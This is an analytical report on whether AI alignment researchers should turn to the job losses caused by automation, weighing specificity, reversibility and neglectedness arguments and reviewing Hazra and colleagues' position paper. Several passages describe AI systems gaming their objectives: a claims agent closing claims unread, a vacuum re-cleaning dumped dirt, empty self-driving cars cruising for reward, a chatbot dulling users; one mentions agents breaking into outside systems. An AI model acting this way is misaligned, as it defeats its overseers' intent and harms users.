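# Should AI Alignment Researchers Work on the Social Disruption Caused by Automation?

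## The question, its terms and its history

Technical alignment researchers work on AI systems themselves, studying how to train, test, interpret and oversee them so that the systems pursue what people intend. A limited number of specialists do this work. AI systems also disrupt people's lives, above all through job loss, and some researchers argue that AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, should address that disruption as well. Others answer that the alignment specialists are needed in their current work. Both sides agree that unemployment matters but disagree about how this small group should spend its time.

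Suppose an insurance company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to process claims. The agent checks the forms against the policies, pays what the company owes and passes doubtful cases to a supervisor. It keeps accurate records and stops when the supervisor tells it to. If the company dismisses 500 clerks within a year, has alignment failed?

The agent is not misaligned in the technical sense, which means pursuing something other than what the people responsible for it intend. The managers intended to get correct claims at a lower cost, and they did. An agent told to shrink the pile of open claims would be misaligned if it closed them unread. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes the same fault with an example from a textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean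 up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

An alignment researcher can change the training of the agent that closes claims unread, test it for this kind of shortcut, or build tools that let the supervisor notice it. What happens to the clerks depends instead on the managers' decision to dismiss staff rather than shorten everyone's week, how the savings are split between shareholders and customers, severance pay, retraining, unemployment insurance, and the tax base of the town where the office stood. Displacement is the replacement of human workers by machines, in single tasks or in whole jobs. If the insurer had kept 100 clerks for the difficult claims, the agent would still have displaced them from the routine ones. Societal adjustment means the changes in jobs, incomes, education, law and institutions by which people cope with automation.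 The company, the clerks and the town would have to adjust even if the agent worked well.

The agent could also be called aligned with the managers and misaligned with the clerks. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes value alignment as a match between an agent's objective and those of the relevant humans "or humanity as a whole", which includes the clerks. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that the term leaves open whether AI should follow goals, interests or values, and whether they should be one person's or a group's. But the broad meaning is of little use for this report's question. If every harmful effect of an intended use counts as misalignment, the 500 dismissals are an alignment problem by definition, but it is still unclear whether a person who studies the inside of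 neural networks can do anything about them.

### Four questions

People who argue about the clerks often have different questions in mind. One is whether anyone should work on societal adjustment, and hardly anyone says no. Another is whether AI safety as a field should include this work, which affects which papers its conferences accept, which projects its funders support and what its training programmes teach. A third is whether AI companies should pay for it. That depends on who owes what to whom, and a company that accepts the obligation can meet it by providing money and hiring economists. This report is about a fourth question, whether technical alignment researchers should themselves move to this work, and an answer to any of the other three does not settle it.

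Whether the future of work is part of AI safety is a separate question from whether alignment researchers should work on it. A funder could decide that it is part of AI safety, pay for twenty new posts and fill them all with labour economists, without any alignment researcher changing jobs. An alignment researcher who trained as an economist might also do well to switch even if no safety conference ever accepts a paper on wages. The most common mistake is to infer a particular specialist's duty from the size of the problem. If 500 people have lost their income, somebody should help them. To show that an expert in AI oversight should do it, one must also show what she would do for them that others couldn't, and what would go undone in her current job.

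"Moving" also comes in degrees. It can mean a new career, a year's secondment, or an afternoon a week spent telling a labour ministry what the next generation of AI systems will probably be able to do. An argument too weak to justify changing careers may still justify giving up an afternoon a week.

### One list in 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put both kinds of work on a single agenda. They drafted it with input from a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. The economy comes first among their short-term priorities, ahead of law and ethics and computer science. They want forecasts of when and in what order machines will take over various jobs, and how this will affect wages. They ask whether educational reform, apprenticeships, infrastructure projects, a different minimum wage or a basic income would help. They note that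 unemployment usually brings unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, but that some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today, have not needed to work for their economic security. They ask what determines whether such groups flourish. They also suspect that GDP per capita may be a bad guide to the health of a heavily automated economy.

They divide the computer science into four areas: verification, validity, security and control. Verification concerns whether the builders built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether it was the right system to build. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means people can correct it while it is running. The agent that closes claims without reading them is a validity problem, while the clerks' dismissal belongs under the economy.

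The agenda is good evidence that some of the field's best-known figures saw adjustment as part of a common project from early on, but much weaker evidence that technical researchers should do that work themselves. Russell and colleagues appear to describe a division of labour. They call the research necessarily interdisciplinary, spread it over economics, law, philosophy and several branches of computing, and describe the economic items as ranging from economics to psychology.

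In the following years the work split into separate subfields. By 2021 Andrus and colleagues described three. AI safety researchers worried mainly about extinction. Fair machine learning researchers worried mainly about the inequality that results when systems classify people, as in decisions about pretrial detention. Researchers studying robots and vehicles that share space with people worried mainly about accidents. Mass unemployment was not the main worry in any of the three.

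### The dispute over distraction

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter is best known for its concern about losing control of civilisation, but the signatories also asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and called for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

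Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They objected that talk of imaginary "powerful digital minds" distracts from what companies are doing now, and named the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also argued that people should not have to adapt to whatever a privileged few decide to build, and that regulation should shape what the companies do. On that view, the insurer's decision to deploy the agent should be examined before anyone designs a retraining scheme for the clerks. Margaret Mitchell, another of the co-authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't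 have."

Bristow and colleagues report the reverse charge from alignment researchers, who worry that working only on present harms might be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. When an interviewer asked Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro (2026) quote this remark in *Whose Safety?* as typical of the field they criticise.

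Job loss does not belong clearly to either side of this quarrel. Both sides mentioned work, but they meant different things by it. The pause letter's concern was machines that leave people with nothing to do. DAIR was mostly concerned with people who already work for or around the industry, such as workers traumatized by filtering AI outputs, or artists whose work companies take without payment. Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone into two camps, which they say cannot capture some disagreements, including whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful tasks. A few writers had tried to bring the camps together even before the letter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites, argued that the social harms of existing systems can magnify existential risks.

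One version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is that such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from those harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt both steps. They suggest that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In three preregistered online experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms, which worried respondents much more. This is decent evidence about newspaper readers, but we can learn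 little from it about research budgets, because a reader can worry about both kinds of harm, while the time a researcher spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and agenda-setting.

Critics continued to make this accusation after the letter. In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, a September 2026 column for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) complained that blind belief in warnings of extinction means missing real risks. His examples were economic and social destabilisation, as AI changes how people work and communicate. So at least some critics now say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the kind of social disruption this report is about.

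### How far apart the communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split by looking at who writes papers with whom. They preferred co-authorship to citations because it records joint work. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of the papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They built the network of authors from the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

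Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations join two authors of the same kind, a share called homophily. Safety and ethics researchers are also less connected through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. Chains of five steps or fewer link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels in the same network are shuffled at random.

The divide between safety and ethics researchers is real but less stark than it first appears. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% count as mixed, because one keyword from each list anywhere in their papers is enough. The homophily figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are arithmetically consistent with the overall 83.1% if the calculation excludes mixed authors or assigns each of them to a side. Either way, the overall figure hides the mixed group. Safety researchers also reach ethics researchers within five steps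 more often than ethics researchers reach one another (15.0%). Roytburg and Miller find that the best-connected 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the shape of the network rather than from the divide.

The study's co-authorship data do not show who reads or learns from whom, and they leave out journals, preprints and company reports. The distraction charge alleges that one community took money or talent from the other, but a lack of joint papers does not show this. The keyword list also puts "job automation" and "economic displacement" under ethics. A paper on displaced clerks therefore counts towards ethics from the start, and the study can't help decide whether it belongs to safety.

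Silva and Oduro's newer count comes closer to that point. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and that year it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. Ethics kept a share of roughly 5% to 7% throughout, so safety did not obviously grow at its expense, although at the machine-learning and language conferences alone the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers had labour or data work as their main subject, and the scheme for sorting safety papers has no category for labour. Neither study covers the journals where economists publish, but almost nobody at the AI conferences works on societal adjustment, so it is hardly a rival camp's subject there.

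### The main positions

One position is that technical alignment researchers should keep working on AI systems. Hazra and co-authors hold that AI safety should treat the future of work as one of its own concerns. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, people will gradually lose the ability to correct the systems and institutions that shape their future, even if no AI seizes power. The indirect-safety argument is that social disruption raises the risk from AI by weakening the politics, institutions or people that keep AI safe. Critics in the tradition of DAIR would put present harms and the conduct of companies first. A middle position is that economists, lawyers and officials should handle most of the adjustment, and alignment researchers should help where their knowledge of AI systems is hard to replace.

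## The case for keeping alignment researchers on AI systems

People who want alignment researchers to stay in their present work make three independent arguments. The specificity argument is that job loss isn't a fault in an AI system, so researchers trained to find and fix such faults have nothing to fix. The reversibility argument is that governments can relieve unemployment after it appears, whereas a loss of control over AI may be impossible to correct. The neglectedness argument is that labour policy has long had its own professions and public budgets, while alignment has only a few hundred specialists.

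### Yudkowsky's Anti-FAQ

In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that he didn't think AI was to blame for the unemployment that had outlasted the 2008 financial crisis, because automation normally frees people for other work. In his example, a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten hot dogs in ten buns. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, five units move to making buns, and the same workforce makes fifteen of each. Something like this happened in developed countries when farmers fell from 95% of the population to 2% without leaving the other 93% unemployed.

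He was puzzled that people weren't finding new jobs as they had after earlier recessions. Automation had not suddenly sped up in 2008, so he looked for things that had changed since the 1950s. The possible causes he listed included monetary policy, occupational licensing, and benefits that shrink so fast as earnings rise that a poor family may keep less than a third of each extra dollar. He also noted that German unemployment fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012, although Germany had twice as many robots per head as the United States.

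Yudkowsky treated superintelligence as a separate subject from unemployment. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled a future in which machines first raise wages by making people more productive and later lower them by taking over their jobs. Yudkowsky doubted that things would get that far, because he thought an AI able to do most human work would probably improve itself far beyond human level before businesses had time to install it everywhere. Everyone would then live happily if its builders had designed it well, but otherwise it would kill everyone and use their atoms for something else.

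Yudkowsky published the piece on the forum LessWrong. When a reader there asked why he had written it, he said he partly hoped to lure young economists into studying how fast an AI could improve itself. He wanted specialists to move towards AI risk, which is the opposite of the move this report considers.

Critics immediately objected that the new machines were different from earlier ones. Kevin Drum argued in Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (2013) that robots would automate cognitive work as well as manual work, and that machines that could do anything a person can would create jobs only for more robots. A LessWrong commenter likewise said that earlier machines had replaced physical strength, while newer ones were replacing intelligence, which seemed to be the last advantage people had. Yudkowsky replied that weavers probably hadn't thought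 of their work as unskilled either, and that people still cooked, drove and did laundry for pay.

The critics' point is stronger now than it was in 2013, when Yudkowsky could fairly say that most automation was ordinary programming with little AI in it. He also expected no long period in which programmers gradually improved broad AI systems through the range of ordinary human ability, but something close to that has arrived. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), systems that had struggled with basic reasoning two years earlier were drafting legal briefs and diagnosing illnesses at expert level. People can therefore lose work to AI for years before anyone builds a superintelligence, which weakens his main reason for thinking AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment.

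His short-term forecast, which runs to 2028, is still open. He did not expect AI to become a significant source of workers who can't find new jobs within those 15 years, and he said that even then he would blame central banks first. His separation of the two subjects has held up better than the order of events he predicted, since a central bank that restored full employment would not have made a superhuman AI any safer.

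### Robotic cars and the definition of alignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) put the specificity argument in mathematical form in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*. Their main example is robotic cars; Shashua co-founded Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use two stories about self-driving cars to distinguish alignment problems from social disruption. In the first, designers reward a fleet of cars for avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed and riding smoothly. One day all the cars stop, the passengers get out, the doors lock, and the empty cars drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed. They score almost perfectly because the designers forgot to reward them for carrying people. This counts as an alignment problem. In the second story, millions of cars work as intended,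 professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this unrest a "butterfly effect" of technology, no different from the unrest that other inventions have caused.

The definition of alignment that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attack covers both stories. They reconstruct it from earlier writing, starting with a verifier, a function that returns 1 if a history of the world agrees with human interests and 0 if it doesn't. A probability distribution over histories is δ-aligned if the verifier returns 1 with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A reward function is (ε, δ)-aligned if every policy that comes within ε of the maximum reward leads to a δ-aligned distribution. They think earlier writers had the strictest version in mind, with ε and δ both zero, so that no policy with the maximum reward may lead to catastrophe.

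The cars that work as intended fail this test. Their driving earns close to the maximum reward, but some of the histories that follow contain unrest, and the verifier returns 0 for those. If the probability of such histories exceeds δ, the reward function is misaligned, however the unrest came about. By the same reasoning, the combustion engine and cattle farming are misaligned because they warm the climate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a definition without boundaries is vacuous, since it makes every technology unsafe and doesn't help engineers decide which systems to worry about.

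Their own definition covers only what happens in a simulator. A system passes if it learns there and its behaviour there is δ-aligned, and any harm that appears only in the real world counts as a butterfly effect or malicious use. The test is practical if a person watching a simulated history can tell whether it is acceptable. If more than a fraction δ of histories are bad, the chance that m random ones all look acceptable is at most e^(−δm), so log(1/ν)/δ acceptable samples give a confidence of 1 − ν. For example, to be 95% confident that at most 1% of histories are bad, someone would have to watch 300 of them and find nothing wrong.

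An engineer can do more with this definition than with the broad one, but its boundary depends on what the designers put into the simulator. If they simulate only roads, the drivers' unemployment falls outside it. If they add a labour market, the simulated histories include the unrest, the person watching rejects them, and the same cars fail. The definition therefore relies on a decision to leave employment out, and provides no independent reason for it. "Butterfly effect" is also a poor name, because it suggests an unpredictable consequence. Anyone can predict that driverless cars will need fewer drivers, and the saving on wages is a large part of their appeal to a taxi company.

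Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a chatbot that a company trains on text, releases to hundreds of millions of users and then lets learn from experience how to make them happy. It might learn that people are happier when they are less intelligent, and use its conversations to make them so for a generation before anyone noticed. They call reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, categorically "not safe" in the real world. They argue that worrying about every side effect of technology draws attention away from cases like this, not that alignment research should be dismissed.

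### Responsibility without a technical fix

People who build AI can be responsible for a harm even if other technologies also cause it. The paper lists carbon dioxide from cars as a butterfly effect, yet governments set emission limits for carmakers, and carmakers aren't excused because cattle also emit greenhouse gases. If a company foresees a harm, profits from what causes it and could reduce it, the company plausibly owes something to the people harmed, even if earlier technologies such as steam engines caused similar harm. The specificity argument therefore doesn't excuse AI companies.

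The argument that specialists should stick to their own technology is stronger for alignment researchers than for car engineers. Engineers could make cars cleaner by redesigning the engine, but improving how a robotic car drives won't give drivers their jobs back. A company could build cars that assist drivers instead of replacing them, but that is a choice about which product to sell, and managers usually make it before an alignment researcher has anything to test.

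Calling the drivers' unemployment an alignment problem may not even help the drivers. If automation increases total output, there is enough to compensate everyone who loses by it, and the remaining obstacles are political and perhaps economic. Skill in training and testing neural networks is little use for either. Treating the two subjects as one could give alignment teams a problem they would handle badly and saddle labour economists with terms that don't fit their work.

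People who favour a broader definition of alignment can fairly reply that calling job loss an alignment risk only draws attention to it. If so, the label doesn't give alignment researchers a reason to change jobs.

### What people can still put right later

Most people who hold this position also think the stakes are higher in alignment than in unemployment. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, an entry in an online FAQ on AI safety, grants that unemployment is a real concern and that AI may take over jobs faster than earlier machines did, but says it is "not the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, take the strongest view of the risk to humanity. In their 2025 book, which the AI Frontiers piece summarises, they argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it. A reviewer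 for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, answered that this "remains unproven". It depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

The reversibility argument applies even if an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose someone gives mass unemployment a 50% chance of causing 50 million deaths, and an AI catastrophe a 0.5% chance of causing 5 billion. The expected toll is 25 million either way. But a government that sees unemployment rising can increase benefits, shorten the working week or hire people itself, and if that fails it can try something else the next year. Much of the harm of unemployment comes from lost income, which a government can replace, and many retired people are content without jobs. If people can no longer correct an AI system, they may not get a second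 attempt. So someone who thinks the two dangers are equally large still has a reason to work on AI first.

The doubtful word in this argument is "can", because workers may wait decades for relief that someone could have given them. The economist Tyler Cowen, in a reply that Yudkowsky added to the Anti-FAQ, pointed out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution came into use in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. He counted more than fifty years of labour market problems from automation. A weaver who lost his trade at thirty in 1785 would have been in his eighties before wages rose much. One of Cowen's readers objected that steam power and industrialisation didn't spread across British industry until the 1830s and 1840s. If so, automation explains less of the delay, but workers still had to live through it.

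Places can also suffer damage that later relief doesn't repair. Suppose the insurer that dismissed its 500 clerks was the largest employer in its town. Younger families move away, shops close, the tax base shrinks and the school loses teachers. If the government raises unemployment benefit five years later, the families won't come back. Some people also suffer permanent harm. Harvey Brenner told a committee of the US Congress in 1979 that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment raised mortality by about 2%. Other researchers have disputed his estimates, but even a much smaller effect would mean deaths that no later policy could reverse.

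Unemployment is often irreversible for the people and towns it hits, and is reversible only in the sense that a society keeps its ability to act. The argument's defenders sometimes imply more than that, but there is still a real difference between unemployment and losing control of AI. Voters in a declining town can organise, change the government and try another policy, while people who have lost control of their AI systems can no longer correct them. The argument also covers only failures that are too large to stop, so it doesn't apply to the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026, which companies managed to stop.

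The argument from reversibility favours work that has to be done in advance. This includes alignment research on very capable systems, but also some of the work of adjusting to automation. A country needs unemployment insurance before layoffs begin, and building a training system that works takes years. The argument therefore strongly supports prioritising alignment research over relief that can wait, but gives less support for prioritising it over these preparations.

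*Capitalism is only the first of our problems*, a LessWrong post about AI and the job market, goes further and argues that every good economic outcome depends on alignment. If very capable AI systems ignored the law, a government couldn't tax their output to pay for a basic income. This is true of such systems, but the insurer's agent already does what its managers intend, and the clerks need help now, whether or not anyone has learned to align more capable systems.

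### How few people work on alignment

When the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made AI risk a major priority, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed importance, neglectedness and tractability as the funder's criteria for choosing causes. Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. If progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people working on it, one more person in a field of N people adds an amount proportional to 1/N. Moving someone from a field of 600 to a field of 60,000 then does more good only if a 1% increase in effort does more than a hundred times as much good in the larger field. The 60,000 is hypothetical, and real returns may not be logarithmic, but the calculation shows how much the value of a move depends on the number of people already in each field.

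*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. These estimates are rough. The author looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, then made an intuitive guess. Readers thought the result was too low, and one said that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 in the dataset. Even if the true number of technical researchers were twice the estimate, it would be only 1,200.

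Funding figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site and a weak source, gives a figure of $110–130 million for philanthropic funding of AI safety in 2024. That excludes what AI companies pay their own safety staff, which may be a large part of total spending.

Labour ministries, job centres, unemployment insurance funds, statistical offices and university departments that have trained labour economists for generations already work on the social side. Their combined budgets are orders of magnitude larger than alignment research's, but most of that money goes to benefits and administration, not to working out what to do about AI. Comparing head counts is also misleading, because many of the staff do necessary work, such as processing unemployment claims, that isn't comparable to alignment research. A fair comparison would count the people who study how jobs, taxes and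 institutions should adapt to AI, but nobody appears to have counted them in a comparable way. There are surely far fewer of them than there are labour economists.

This weakens the argument, since a large profession can still neglect a new problem. Silva and Oduro found hardly any papers on labour at the AI conferences. But economists publish elsewhere, and they and others have already done much of the work of estimating which occupations are exposed to AI. Neglect by AI researchers doesn't show that a subject is neglected overall. At most, the evidence shows that both specialities are small and that only adjustment can recruit from a large neighbouring profession.

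Alignment is also becoming less neglected. According to the 2025 analysis, the number of technical staff is growing by 21% a year, and an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. If a quarter of them found technical posts, they would roughly double the 2025 head count. An extra beginner would then add much less than in 2016. But the newcomers need experienced researchers to supervise them, and when one leaves for labour policy, the field loses that supervision as well as the person's own research. The task is also growing. One reader of the analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30–40% a year, faster than the number working on its safety.

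A funder concerned about how people adjust to automation can choose from many labour economists, but few people outside alignment research could replace an experienced researcher who left to work on adjustment. The exception is such work that requires her knowledge of AI systems, because economists who could do it might be no easier to find than she is.

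## The case for counting the future of work as AI safety

Someone can accept that the insurer's agent has no fault and still think that AI safety should cover the 500 dismissals. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, complain that safety research concentrates on misuse, manipulation and rogue AI, and pays less attention to AI's effects on society over the following years. They think that AI's most serious near-term danger may be the loss of "human agency and economic dignity" at work. They presented the paper in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where it won an award for outstanding position papers (papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results).

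Hazra and colleagues address AI researchers directly and call for an overhaul of both research practices and governance. They argue that researchers want to create beneficial and aligned AI, and AI which destroys livelihoods isn't beneficial. That argument would cover almost any harm from AI, so the case for counting work as AI safety has to rest on the particular risks they describe and on what they want researchers to do about them.

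### Six risks

The first risk is technical debt, a programmer's term for the problems a quick fix causes later. Companies that release models without enough testing save time, but other people suffer the consequences of the errors. Hazra and colleagues connect this to household finances through two standard theories of saving. In the life-cycle hypothesis, people save while they work to keep the same standard of living in retirement. In the permanent-income hypothesis, people base their spending on the income they expect in the long run, so one bad year changes it little. Both theories assume that people can roughly predict their income. A claims clerk who fears for her job has to guess, so she spends less and saves more as a precaution.

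This is a plausible account of the clerk's finances, but technical debt has little to do with it. The insurer could do without her because the agent worked well. If the agent had got every tenth claim wrong, the managers would have kept more clerks to check its work. Better testing, which Hazra and colleagues want, could therefore speed up displacement.

They also fear that automation will spread faster than people can adapt. Nurses in one study they cite were anxious about losing their jobs, programmers in another worked 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, and the head of a large software company said he would hire no engineers in 2025. Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI favours high-skilled workers and displaces low-skilled ones. But in other studies they cite, Felten and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were more exposed to language models, and Hui and colleagues found that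 generative AI hurt even the best-performing freelancers. An occupation can be exposed to AI without losing jobs, so both patterns could be real, but a government planning a retraining scheme would need to know whether it would be retraining warehouse workers or programmers.

Two further risks concern who gains from automation. Hazra and colleagues use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's distinction between inclusive institutions, which let many people take part in the economy, and extractive ones, which concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. They consider generative AI companies extractive because the investors live on capital and lose nothing when wages fall. The second risk is a similar concentration between countries, since rich countries have the data centres, the training data and the leading companies, while poorer ones buy the products and have little say over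 the rules.

The remaining risks are damage to learning and the use of copyrighted work. In a study by Bastani and colleagues, students who relied on GPT-4 during maths practice did worse when they had to work alone. Writers and artists face competition from systems that companies trained on their work without permission. Hazra and colleagues say companies do this partly because finding and bargaining with millions of copyright owners can cost more than the companies expect to lose in court. They consider it unfair that the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a single non-negotiable payment of $2,500 for the use of a book in training.

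Some of these concerns aren't about work in the ordinary sense. A pupil who relies on GPT-4 hasn't lost a job, and a novelist may deserve payment for a pirated book even if her sales are rising. "The future of work" has come to cover most of the social criticism of generative AI, so it is hard to tell what a safety researcher who accepted the argument should do first.

### How good is the evidence?

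The most striking figure in the paper is a 21% fall in writing and coding job posts after the release of ChatGPT. It comes from a 2024 study of online freelance work by Demirci and colleagues, who also found a 17% fall in posts for image work after image generators appeared. Hazra and colleagues first describe the 21% as a plain fall, but later as a fall relative to posts for manual-intensive jobs. If clients used to advertise 100 jobs of each kind every week and manual posts then rose to 110, a relative fall of 21% would leave 87 writing and coding posts, 13% fewer than before. If manual posts instead fell to 90, it would leave 71, or 29% fewer.

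The comparison with manual jobs makes the figure better evidence about ChatGPT, because it allows for changes in the overall demand for freelancers. The figure doesn't measure how many posts disappeared. Posts are also only advertisements, so a copywriter who finds fewer of them may have moved to other work. An effect like this should appear first in freelancing, because a client who needs fewer articles doesn't post the next job, while the insurer has to dismiss people. The study is decent early evidence that AI reduced demand for certain tasks, but it can't show lasting unemployment.

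Hazra and colleagues also cite an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. These figures include workers who would do their tasks faster as well as those who would lose their jobs.

To show that AI in science mainly helps the best scientists, Hazra and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint that has since been discredited. Its author, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, was then an economics doctoral student at MIT. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he claimed that at an American company with over 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents than teams without it. Hazra and colleagues relied on his further claim that top scientists could pick out the tool's promising suggestions while others wasted resources on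 false positives.

In *Assuring an accurate research record*, a statement of 16 May 2025, MIT declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the preprint's withdrawal. MIT did not name the author, but Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the case under his name. Hazra and colleagues first posted their paper in April, before MIT's statement, but their version of 11 July still cites the study as evidence.

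This weakens the argument only slightly. The study supported one point within one of the six risks, and the case that AI will displace writers or clerks doesn't depend on it. But that point is now unsupported, as is the inference that AI will set back junior researchers in particular. Stanford notes that two leading MIT economists had praised the study and that the European Central Bank had referred to it, so the mistake doesn't show that machine-learning researchers are unusually bad judges of economics. It does show why people who move into a new subject need colleagues there, who are more likely to hear when a famous result is discredited.

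### Who could carry out the recommendations

Hazra and colleagues make six recommendations. Some include work for people who build and study AI systems, while others require laws, money or political organisation.

| Recommendation | Work that needs machine-learning skill | Work for others |
|---|---|---|
| Support displaced workers | Unspecified safeguards in automated systems | Governments expand unemployment insurance, safety nets and retraining |
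| Promote workers' interests through competition | Building models with open data and weights | Companies agree to release them; officials limit the dominance of large firms |
| Establish whether AI wrote a text | More reliable detectors | Schools, universities and conferences change their rules |
| Watermark AI output | Watermarks that are hard to remove, and tests of them | Legislatures make watermarks compulsory |
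| Pay creators for training data | Tools to audit data and trace each creator's contribution | Legislatures require disclosure and royalties |
| Prevent companies from capturing their regulators | None | Unions, advocacy groups, small firms and AI makers take part in policy |

Watermarking, detection and data attribution are real technical problems. A text watermark slightly changes how a model chooses its words, leaving a pattern that anyone who knows it can find with a statistical test. A detector has no such pattern to look for, so it relies on style. Hazra and colleagues grant that detectors sometimes accuse people who wrote their own text, and that detection becomes impossible once someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples). They say that fine-tuning an OpenAI model this way costs less than $50. Their recommendations also conflict, because if a company publishes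 a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone who runs a copy can switch off the watermark.

Data attribution involves more mathematics. To divide royalties, Hazra and colleagues favour a scheme built on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings. Each member gets the average of what they add across all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose a model would earn nothing without the books of two authors, $6 million with only the first author's books, $2 million with only the second's, and $10 million with both. The first author adds $6 million if she joins first and $8 million if she joins second, so she gets $7 million. The second adds $2 million or $4 million and gets $3 million. With 20 publishers there are over a million combinations, and an exact answer would require the value of a model trained on each. Approximating it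 with less computation is a job for machine-learning researchers.

None of this would help the insurance clerks. A watermark on the agent's letters won't bring back their jobs, and a royalty scheme pays people whose work is in the training data. Displaced copywriters and illustrators might be paid for past work, but the payment could be small. The recommendations that would help the clerks most are unemployment insurance, retraining and a stronger voice for workers, which are matters for governments and unions.

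The paper makes a better case that society should act than that safety researchers should change their work. It first recommends that AI researchers be aware of displacement and "address safeguards" when they automate something, but it doesn't describe a safeguard. Its best suggestion for technical researchers isn't among its six recommendations. It comes where Hazra and colleagues criticise benchmarks for medical AI, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Such a test may score how well an AI makes decisions in an emergency department without measuring what happens to the staff who now make them. A researcher could change the test to measure how well a nurse decides with the AI's help, compared with the nurse or the AI alone. Developers who competed on that score would have a reason to build systems that nurses can use well.

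### Three opposing views

Hazra and colleagues describe three objections to their position but answer only one. One they leave unanswered is that markets will adapt, as they did when the Industrial Revolution displaced artisans and created new industries. A possible reply is their point elsewhere in the paper that generative AI, unlike earlier technologies, can automate complex cognitive tasks in several sectors. A clerk who leaves insurance for another office job may find the same kind of AI agent doing the work there. British workers also waited a long time for their wages to rise, which is another reason not to be satisfied with a market that adapts eventually.

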